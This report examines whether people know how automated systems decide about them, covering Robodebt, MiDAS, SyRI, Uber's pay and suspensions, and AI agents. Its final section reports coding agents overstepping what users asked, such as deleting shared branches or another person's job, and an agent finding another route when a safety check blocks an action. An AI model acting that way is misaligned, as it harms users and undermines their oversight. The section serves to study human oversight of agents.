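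The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which people often confuse with SyRI, involved a different system at the tax authority. Over more than a decade, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

These parents knew that their payments had stopped and that demands had arrived, but they didn't know why the authority had chosen them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model, in use from 2013, that gave applications a risk score and treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but was not told what had raised them, so parents could not have got an explanation even from that official. Some parents who asked for their files received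 pages that the authority had almost entirely blacked out.

The model did not select every victim of the scandal. In one 2014 case, the authority stopped payments to about 300 families because they used the same childminding agency. Parents could not tell from their letters whether an algorithm had picked them out.

The tax authority also kept a list of about 270,000 people it associated with possible fraud. It began writing to them in 2021, after journalists revealed that the list existed.

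### The United Kingdom: advances and bank accounts

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to choose which requests for Universal Credit advances its staff should review. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age, and an advance is a loan for new claimants who need money before their first payment.

In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on an internal fairness analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" in whom the model selected, including by age, disability and nationality. The DWP replied that a human always makes the final decision. Human review matters for accuracy but does little to make claimants aware of the model. A claimant whose advance is late can't tell whether a model chose her request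 for review or the office was busy. As with a credit refusal, she also can't detect a disparity between groups from her own case.

In December 2025 the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act became law. It allows the Department for Work and Pensions to require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above the limit. This test is much simpler than a machine-learning model, and claimants can look up the savings limit. But a woman who holds her late mother's money until the estate is settled may not know that her bank has reported the account until the department contacts her.

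### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme used income averaging rather than a statistical profile. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and, according to Services Australia, continued under several names until late 2019. The agency took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency treated the difference as undeclared income.

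Suppose a student earns A$26,000 by working full time for half the year, then claims a benefit for the other half and correctly reports that she earns nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200 (an invented rule), the software calculates that she received too much in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits:

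13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200

The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of ‘income averaging’ lacked basic common sense* notes that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because Australia's tax year and academic year don't line up.

People who received a Robodebt notice knew that the government wanted money, but many did not know that it had averaged their income. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the early letters for leaving out important information, including the phone number of the team handling the scheme. Debts could go back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a person who worked out the mistake might need payslips from an employer that had closed. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, some people couldn't respond because of disability, disadvantage or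 distress.

The public learned about the problem long before the scheme ended. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says that Robodebt was heavily criticised by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019. During that time, several people won cases at a tribunal that rejected averaging. The tribunal did not generally publish decisions at that level, so these rulings did little to inform others.

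The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in July 2023 that averaging as the agency used it was neither accurate nor lawful. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

People need different information to challenge a calculation than to challenge a statistical profile. The student could refute her debt with her payslips if someone told her how the agency had calculated it, because the calculation used a false figure for her earnings. If a model flags Ellen's brother because people with similar records have often broken the rules, every fact it used may be correct, leaving him nothing to refute. He would need to know that a profile had selected him before he could ask whether its factors were fair and whether anyone had examined his own case.

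### Michigan: fraud findings that people never saw

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide whether people had committed fraud. The system, MiDAS, followed fixed rules, and *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When an employer's records disagreed with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system treated her silence as proof that she had lied on purpose. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also said that any false information was unintentional.

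A consultant had advised the agency to explain its suspicions on the form and make clear that a reply was required. The agency's new questionnaire did neither, and it did not warn people that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

The software then sent notices of its decision, which became final after 30 days without an appeal. The state could take the money from tax refunds and wages, including a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Because MiDAS also reviewed old claims, many of these people had stopped receiving benefits and had little reason to check their accounts with the agency. Five of them sued, and each gave an account of how the news arrived:

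| Plaintiff | Where the agency sent its notices | How the plaintiff reported finding out |
|---|---|---|
| Patti Jo Cahoo | Online account, with email alerts | From her credit report, when she was considering bankruptcy |
| Kristen Mendyk | An address she had left | When she tried to claim benefits again in 2017 |
| Khadija Cole | Online account, with email alerts | From a statement of debt in the post in 2016 |
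| Michelle Davison | An old address, then her new one | When the state intercepted her 2015 tax refund |
| Hyon Pak | Online account, with email alerts | When the state intercepted his tax refund in 2016 |

Some of these accounts are open to doubt. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted emails from the agency, though she said they were generic and did not look important. Somebody, possibly Pak's wife, opened his online account on the day the agency posted its findings. In later agreements with the agency, Mendyk and Cole admitted fraud, although Mendyk maintained she had made a mistake.

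*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2023 federal appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, held that two agency supervisors were immune from the four remaining plaintiffs' claims. MiDAS had sent all four a questionnaire and notices months or years before the state took any money, and no clear precedent made that procedure unlawful. The court did not decide whether the forms themselves were adequate. Sending a notice may satisfy the law, but it is poor evidence that the recipient knows what it contains, especially when letters come back marked undeliverable, as several of Mendyk's did.

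The 93% error rate that news reports often give for MiDAS comes from a review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator, or about 70% overall. The software may have passed on different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't prove that investigators halved the error rate.

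In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They may have owed the overpayment, but they should not have been penalized or labeled as having committed fraud. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in a separate lawsuit.

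### What the public has heard about

Few people seem to know that governments use such software at all. For Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the research institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 UK residents in autumn 2024 whether they had heard of eight uses of AI. The results for seven of them were:

| Use of AI | Had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% |
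| Face recognition in policing | 90% |
| General-purpose chatbots and similar language models | 61% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% |
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | 24% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% |

Media coverage probably explains much of this ranking. Hardly anyone in Britain had ridden in a driverless car, but newspapers had written about them for years. Face recognition is also easy to picture, and people can see the camera vans that police use for it on high streets, but they can't see a benefit office's software.

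The 18% comes from a question about eligibility, so it doesn't directly measure awareness of fraud detection. Someone might know that the government uses software to look for fraud without knowing that it also uses software to assess claims, or the reverse. The figure also covers the whole public, and only about one adult in eight was on Universal Credit at the time, so claimants could be much better informed than average. But earlier surveys found that people with less money and education tend to know less about algorithms.

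Awareness had barely changed since the institutes' previous survey in 2022–23, but more people were worried. The share who were concerned about AI in welfare assessment rose from 44% to 59%. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats such comparisons as indicative, since the two samples differed. The later survey also told everyone about each use before asking how they felt, so people could be concerned about something they had only just learned existed. (In slides from about October 2025, Modhvadia, in *How do people feel about AI?*, still described two waves of the survey.)

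The researchers asked about personal experience with chatbots but not with welfare assessment, because people would probably struggle to say whether they had experienced it.

### Whether public registers reach the people affected

Several governments have tried to make their software visible by listing it online. The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Entries typically list a system's purpose, its operator and the data it uses.

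These registers have had large gaps. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government bodies had told it about 433 AI systems, 5% of which were in the Dutch register. The register has grown a good deal since then, but there is no full count of the algorithms in use, so its completeness is unknown. The British government announced in February 2024 that departments would have to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but in January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records. The British rules also let departments withhold details that could undermine fraud prevention, so fraud detection systems are among the easiest to leave out.

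There is little published evidence about who reads the registers. Journalists, researchers and lawyers can use them to find systems worth examining, and claimants may benefit indirectly. But few people who get a letter about an overpayment are likely to search a national register of software. It would be useful to ask people whom an agency has recently investigated whether they had heard of the register, then give them its web address and see whether they could find the system that selected them.

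Even with a complete register, Ellen's brother would learn only that a fraud model exists. To learn that the model had flagged *him*, he would need a letter from the agency or access to something like SyRI's register of risk reports. An agency could state in every such letter that software had selected the case and where to find that software in the register. This would cost little and reach people who had been flagged, though only those the agency contacts.

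### The case for secrecy

Agencies argue that fraudsters would exploit any information about how the software works. In the SyRI case, the Dutch state said that citizens could adjust their conduct if they knew the model and its indicators. The argument has some force. The legislative papers gave the example of a person with several lock-up garages and many vehicles registered in a short time. Someone running an undeclared car business could read that and register some of the cars in a relative's name.

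Disclosing the factors a fraud detection system uses helps fraudsters more with some factors than with others. A claimant can't change her age to avoid suspicion. If the software looks for conflicts between what she told two agencies, she can avoid being flagged by telling both the truth, which is what the government wants, or by telling both the same lie, which may be difficult if an employer also reports her wages. Disclosure is riskiest for factors that are easy to change and only loosely connected to fraud, which are also the factors most likely to flag innocent people.

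Critics of secrecy reply that an agency can state that a system exists and what kinds of information it considers without publishing the points or the cut-off. Ellen's brother would then know that a second adult at his address and a jump in savings might draw attention, and could explain both in advance. A fraudster would know this too, but not how many warning signs he could show without being flagged. An agency can make his risk harder to judge by also investigating a small random sample of claimants, which would show whether fraud is shifting to cases the model doesn't flag.

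Amsterdam was more open about a model called Smart Check, which it built to select welfare applications for investigation using 15 characteristics, according to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*. The city discussed the model with a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who opposed it, and gave journalists access to it. It abandoned Smart Check after a pilot in which the model still treated some groups unfairly. The pilot was too short to show whether openness would have helped fraudsters, but outsiders could examine the model's fairness, which the judges in the SyRI case could not do for that system.

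A list of factors would not let a person check whether her own score was correct. The Hague District Court left room for a compromise, because it objected to secrecy without other legal safeguards to make up for it. For example, an independent body could inspect the points and the cut-off in confidence.

The argument for secrecy is also much weaker where software calculates a debt. Robodebt's letters could have explained averaging without helping anyone hide income, because the tax office already had the figures. An agency that fears tipping off a suspect can wait until the investigation closes before telling her that a model selected her, but SyRI's legislation did not require even this delayed notice.

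## What platform workers work out about dispatch, pay and discipline

Drivers and couriers who get their work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo know that software manages them, because every job reaches them through the app. They also have a strong motive to study it, since a driver who correctly guesses where the next good job will come from earns more that evening. Even with this motive and daily exposure, they become suspicious but work out only parts of the system, mostly the parts that affect their own records. They find it much harder to discover how the software treats other workers.

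### What the software decides

When a passenger requests a ride, software chooses which driver to offer it to, a step called dispatch. The driver has a few seconds to accept or decline, and the platform records her answer. Software also sets her pay. In Britain, Uber used to calculate fares from time and distance and keep a fixed commission of 20%, later 25%. In 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing", in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the inputs, such as the pick-up point, the time of day and the probability that someone will cancel, but Uber does not disclose the others.

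Bonuses can differ between drivers too. In *The House Always Wins*, Dubal describes an Uber driver, Domingo, who was offered $100 for completing his 96th ride. The offers changed every week, and some weeks his friends got an offer when he did not.

Passengers rate drivers after each trip, and low ratings or signs of fraud can lead a platform to suspend a driver's account, which workers call deactivation. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions, document shows*, Uber temporarily suspended some European drivers after its systems flagged them as taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares. A driver who took a longer route to avoid a flooded road would know her reason, but it would not show up if a program only compared her route with the shortest one.

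Platforms explain little about how they handle dispatch, pay and discipline. Human Rights Watch (2025) examined seven large US platforms and found that six used algorithms with opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay.

### How workers find out

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and read drivers' posts in online forums for *Working with Machines* (2015), one of the first studies of the subject. Drivers used the forums to work out how the apps assigned work, and some acted on their theories. One driver who wanted a break without logging off parked among other drivers so that the app would be more likely to send requests to them.

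Rosenblat and Stark followed Uber drivers' forums for nine months and interviewed seven drivers for *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016). Drivers at that time had to accept a trip without seeing the destination. They saw a map of areas with "surge" pricing, where high demand had pushed up fares, but experienced drivers advised newcomers not to chase the surge because it would often be gone when they arrived. Chen, Mislove and Wilson had already found that the vast majority of surges were short-lived in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015). They ran 43 copies of the passenger app at once in parts of San Francisco and Manhattan.

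Workers also compare screenshots, and sometimes experiment on the app. Suppose a driver declines two badly paid jobs and then waits 15 minutes for another offer. She may conclude that the app is punishing her. If offers arrive at random and the average wait is 10 minutes, the probability of waiting at least *t* minutes is

e^(−t/10)

which is 22% for 15 minutes. More than one wait in five would be that long with no punishment at all. If declining a job really did lengthen the next wait by 20%, she would need to record about 400 waits after declining and 400 after accepting to have a good chance (80%) of detecting it. She would also have to decline jobs at random. In real life she declines the badly paid ones, which may come when business is slow and waits are longer anyway.

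A group of workers can collect 800 waits much faster than one worker can. Calacci and Pentland worked with organisers at Shipt, a US grocery delivery service, on a tool that pooled workers' pay records from screenshots (*Bargaining with the Black-Box*, 2022). They found that a new pay algorithm had raised some workers' pay and lowered others', so two workers who disagreed about whether it had cut pay could both have been right. A similar project, FairFare, uses US drivers' records to estimate how much of each fare the platform keeps. According to Binns and colleagues, FairFare influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare and other details of a ride before they accept it.

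### The records of 258 Uber drivers

Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford did the largest study of this kind with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Data protection law lets people in the UK and the EU demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers combined the records that 258 UK drivers had obtained from Uber this way, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical driver's records came in 40 to 45 files. No trip number connected the payments to the journeys, so the researchers matched them by time.

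| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare on the median trip | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

(The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but before expenses such as fuel. The last row compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024, and ignores Uber's other costs.)

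Uber drivers' hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting time counts as work and by 3% if it doesn't. An employment tribunal has ruled that it does, but Uber still doesn't pay for it. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers say this drop is larger than the one across the whole sample, which makes sense only if £18.52 and £17.07 are not adjusted for inflation.

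Before the study came out, Uber had responded to media reports that its cut could reach 47%. A spokesman said that such shares were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for years. The Oxford data partly support him, because Uber's share still averaged 25% per trip. But that average can stay the same while Uber's share of the total money rises. Suppose five passengers pay £8, £12, £12, £20 and £40, and Uber keeps −5% (a loss), 29%, 29%, 31% and 41% of their fares. The average share is 25% and the median is 29%, yet Uber keeps £29.16 of the £92, or 32%. In the real data, Binns and colleagues similarly found that Uber tended to take a larger share of higher fares, and that drivers earned less per minute on those trips.

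Uber now shows drivers its average share each week. It subtracts passenger discounts and outside fees before calculating that share, but the researchers didn't, so a driver can't directly compare her figure with theirs.

The evidence that pay became less predictable is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers trained models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 details, such as its distance and the time of day. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' accumulated knowledge may have lost its value. But in the same results, a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019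 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. Patterns from years earlier still predicted pay well, so an experienced driver's knowledge probably still had some value. Changes in Uber's records may partly explain the drop to −54, since at least one field changed its meaning in February 2022.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The 258 drivers are a small share of the about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, and all of them had signed up with an organisation that campaigns for drivers, perhaps because they already had problems with Uber. The researchers also could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of other changes at the time, such as changes in the number of drivers on the road.

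### Which suspicions were right

A few months after the change, the researchers discussed the data with 15 drivers. Many doubted that Uber took only 25%. "They want to hide how much commission they are taking from you," one said. Uber had stopped showing them what passengers paid, so some asked the passengers, and one driver learned that a £64 fare had earned him £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking. Asking helped drivers understand single trips but probably made their pay look worse overall than it was, because they had more reason to ask when a job seemed underpaid.

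Drivers had also noticed that they were waiting longer, and blamed Uber for recruiting too many people. Some suspected that the app sent them fewer jobs if they declined offers. The data contain only indirect evidence about this. Drivers whose pay had held up tended to have somewhat higher acceptance rates, but the difference was small and could have other causes.

Courts have settled a few questions that workers could not. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

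| What workers suspected or assumed | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| A surge will be over before you reach it | Largely right when researchers tested it in 2015 |
| Missing a shift costs you later ones (Deliveroo, Italy) | Right, according to the Bologna court |
| Uber takes more than 25% | Right for the median trip, wrong for the average |
| Drivers wait longer because Uber recruited too many | Right about the waiting, unproven about the cause |
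| The new system cut every driver's pay | Wrong for 21 of 114 drivers |
| The app ignores drivers who decline jobs | Unknown without Uber's dispatch records |
| The app holds back the last trip before a bonus | Unknown, for the same reason |

Drivers were most often right about things they could see in their own week, such as waiting times. No driver could have worked out from her own earnings that Uber took a larger share of higher fares, or that a fifth of her colleagues were better off.

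The table leaves out a more serious suspicion, that platforms set each worker's pay according to what that person will accept. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, describes dynamic pay as continually testing what rates workers will take. In February 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was targeting different trips to different drivers based on their preferences and "behavioral patterns". He said it now estimated a price for every trip "based on the driver", aiming to offer each driver the right trip at the right price. His remarks suggest that pay depends partly on who the driver is, but neither they nor the Oxford study can show how often two drivers are offered different pay for the same trip, or how large the difference is. As with personalised prices in shops, finding out would require comparing offers for the same job at the same moment and ruling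 out chance.

### Finding out why an account was suspended

Workers know at once when a platform deactivates them, but they often don't know why, or whether a person was involved. *The Gig Trap* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) draws on interviews with 95 US platform workers between 2021 and 2023 and a 2023 survey of 127 in Texas. Simet and Bacciarelli, of Human Rights Watch, report that nearly a third of those surveyed said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Platforms later cleared nearly half of these workers of wrongdoing.

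These shares come to about 40 and just under 20 people. The respondents were not a random sample, and all of them worked in a state with weak labour protections, so the figures are weak evidence of how often US platforms deactivate workers. The shares could be too high if workers with a grievance were keener to answer, or too low if those who had lost their accounts for good were harder to find. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether an algorithm was responsible, which deactivated workers have trouble finding out.

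On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several cases that European drivers, supported by Worker Info Exchange, had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that this human involvement was little more than symbolic, so those drivers had the rights that EU law gives people who are subject to automated decisions.

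The court also held that drivers were entitled to an explanation of automated decisions about their work, including how Uber used their data to allocate jobs and set pay. The companies could not refuse just by claiming that the information was a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly on credit scoring two years later. Both rulings entitle people to an explanation of their own cases, so a driver who receives one still doesn't know how the software treated anyone else. The Oxford researchers addressed this by combining the results of hundreds of individual requests.

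In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automated suspensions between 2018 and 2022, according to Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). The authority also found that Uber had failed to inform drivers about its automated decisions. The case began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The ruling came about six years after they first complained.

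Uber is appealing the fine. It says it abandoned the policies years ago and that people now review such decisions. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία* reports that Uber argues the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 across Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That count excludes drivers whom Uber temporarily suspended on suspicion of fraud, who also lost income.

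### What platforms in the EU will have to tell workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, would give workers much of this information without a lawsuit. By a worker's first day at the latest, a platform must tell her in writing:

- that it uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them
- what those systems monitor, including customer ratings
- which kinds of decisions they make or support
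- the main factors they consider, how much each one counts, and how her own data or behaviour affects the result
- the grounds on which the platform may suspend her account or refuse to pay her

Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, and the platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can also ask for a human review. These rules cover people who are genuinely self-employed as well as employees. Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025) notes that the directive also bars platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting personal data while she is not working or offering to work.

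A driver who suspects that declining jobs reduces the offers she gets later could then check whether the list of factors includes her acceptance rate. If it does, she was right, though she still won't know how many jobs she can decline before her offers drop. If it doesn't, she has to trust that the list is complete. The list also can't show whether the software has treated her worse than her colleagues. For this, the directive relies partly on workers' representatives. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their systems, including on equal treatment, at least every two years, and must involve the representatives when they do.

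EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. Germany had not yet published a draft, and its labour ministry said the government was still coordinating its position, as dpa-AFX's *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (2026) reports. A directive binds governments, and workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. So a courier in Berlin can't yet use the directive to demand the list of factors, though she can ask her platform for a copy of her own data, as the British drivers did.

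## Whether users know what their AI agents did

Ellen, the nurse from the opening section, asked an AI agent to find and book a hotel for her sister's wedding. Unlike a refused borrower or a suspended driver, she knows that software acted for her and why, but she may know little about what it did between her request and the confirmation.

### The decisions inside one request

Suppose the agent found 60 hotels but opened the pages of only nine. It gave the hotel Ellen's phone number and took the non-refundable rate, which the site had preselected. It started a second agent, or sub-agent, to look up trains. It also connected to her email account to collect the confirmation, and the connection stayed open afterwards. Ellen would probably call all of this one decision. Products differ, but a typical one would show her roughly this much:

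| Decision | Agent's summary | Approval prompt | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 59 hotels | Perhaps two runners-up | No | The pages it opened, but no hotel it never found |
| Share her phone number | Seldom | Sometimes, before it sends the form | Yes |
| Accept the non-refundable rate | The price, perhaps not the terms | The price, before payment | Yes, if she knows where to look |
| Start a sub-agent | Seldom | Sometimes | Yes, often in a separate log |
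| Keep access to her email | No | Only when it first asks for access | The original permission, but not that it is still active |

Programmers can also be unaware of what their AI agents did. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, gives examples involving the company's coding agent, adapted from an internal incident log. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user typed "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. A summary that read only "job cancelled" would have omitted that the agent guessed which job to delete.

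### Approving actions without checking them

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had turned these prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

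Experienced users may still be paying attention to their agents. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, and they had to be watching to do that. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the difference as small, and nobody knows how closely experienced users watched the turns they didn't interrupt.

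Claude Code users who kept permission prompts on approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many were clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfectly careful user would approve 98% of prompts if 98% were for harmless commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. They may read plans more carefully, or they may reject a plan to ask for a better one.

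In one experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

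Anthropic published the results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers did worse after more prompts, since the stakes were equally low throughout. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so many will get past 50 prompts.

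The automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans since 14 August 2026, and in October the company announced that it would extend auto mode to most Claude apps. Users may now be safer but know less about what the agent does, because they no longer see each action before it happens. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way to continue. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its similar mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

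Auto mode also misses some actions. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, auto mode let 17% through. A user who relied on it would not have been prompted about these.

Requiring users to approve an AI agent's actions doesn't reliably prevent actions they didn't ask for. Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so the mode may not explain the whole gap. But in at least some of the manual sessions, the user had probably approved the harmful action.

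### Who reads code written by AI

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. About 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

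| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company now had 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, so people reviewed more code than before while also letting far more through unreviewed. Human reviewers looked at about 211 of the 310, up from 89 of the original 100. No colleague looked at the other 99 or so, up from 11.

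Reviewers had too much code to read, but they did not neglect AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and received slightly more comments. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

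The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the researchers found no sudden drop in quality. They warn that this measure misses many defects. Code can also work well without anyone knowing what is in it.

These figures reflect what colleagues did more than what the person who used the agent did. A developer might read every line the agent wrote before submitting it, or none of it, and the company's records would look the same. A reviewer who approved the code without commenting may also have read it.

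*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a weaker pattern in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for much of it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than others', at about 50%, in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can explain only part of the difference.

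Some companies have deliberately abandoned human review of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software firm StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The developers surveyed for the same paper said AI review tools helped with speed and quality, but those who used them did not report less trouble keeping up.

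### What people notice and remember

There seem to be few, if any, direct studies of whether people can recall what an agent did. In a simple study, participants would delegate a task to an agent and list its actions from memory an hour later, and researchers would compare the list with the agent's log. The study could adapt the method of *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which participants watched an agent work through manipulative web pages without knowing that the study was about manipulation. Participants could skip an action they disagreed with, and letting the playback continue counted as approval. Asking them afterwards what they had let pass would test their awareness more directly.

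The closest existing evidence comes from tests of whether people notice an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew some Python programming completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. For example, code meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

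They fixed the mistake in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required checks, but what they did often could not have revealed the problem. Some reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. They could have exposed the refund mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the total came to zero. In five tasks, participants ran a test that exposed the mistake but did not recognise what the result meant.

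Knowing Python helped people find these mistakes, but using AI agents frequently did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of them and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Feedback may also have helped. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this increase. Their confidence barely changed.

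Dissanayake and colleagues planted these mistakes in short exercises, and people fixed between 8% and 75% of them, depending on the task, so the overall rate of 39% can't be applied to office work. The study also tested whether people knew the result was wrong, but someone could spot a wrong total without knowing anything else about what the agent had done.

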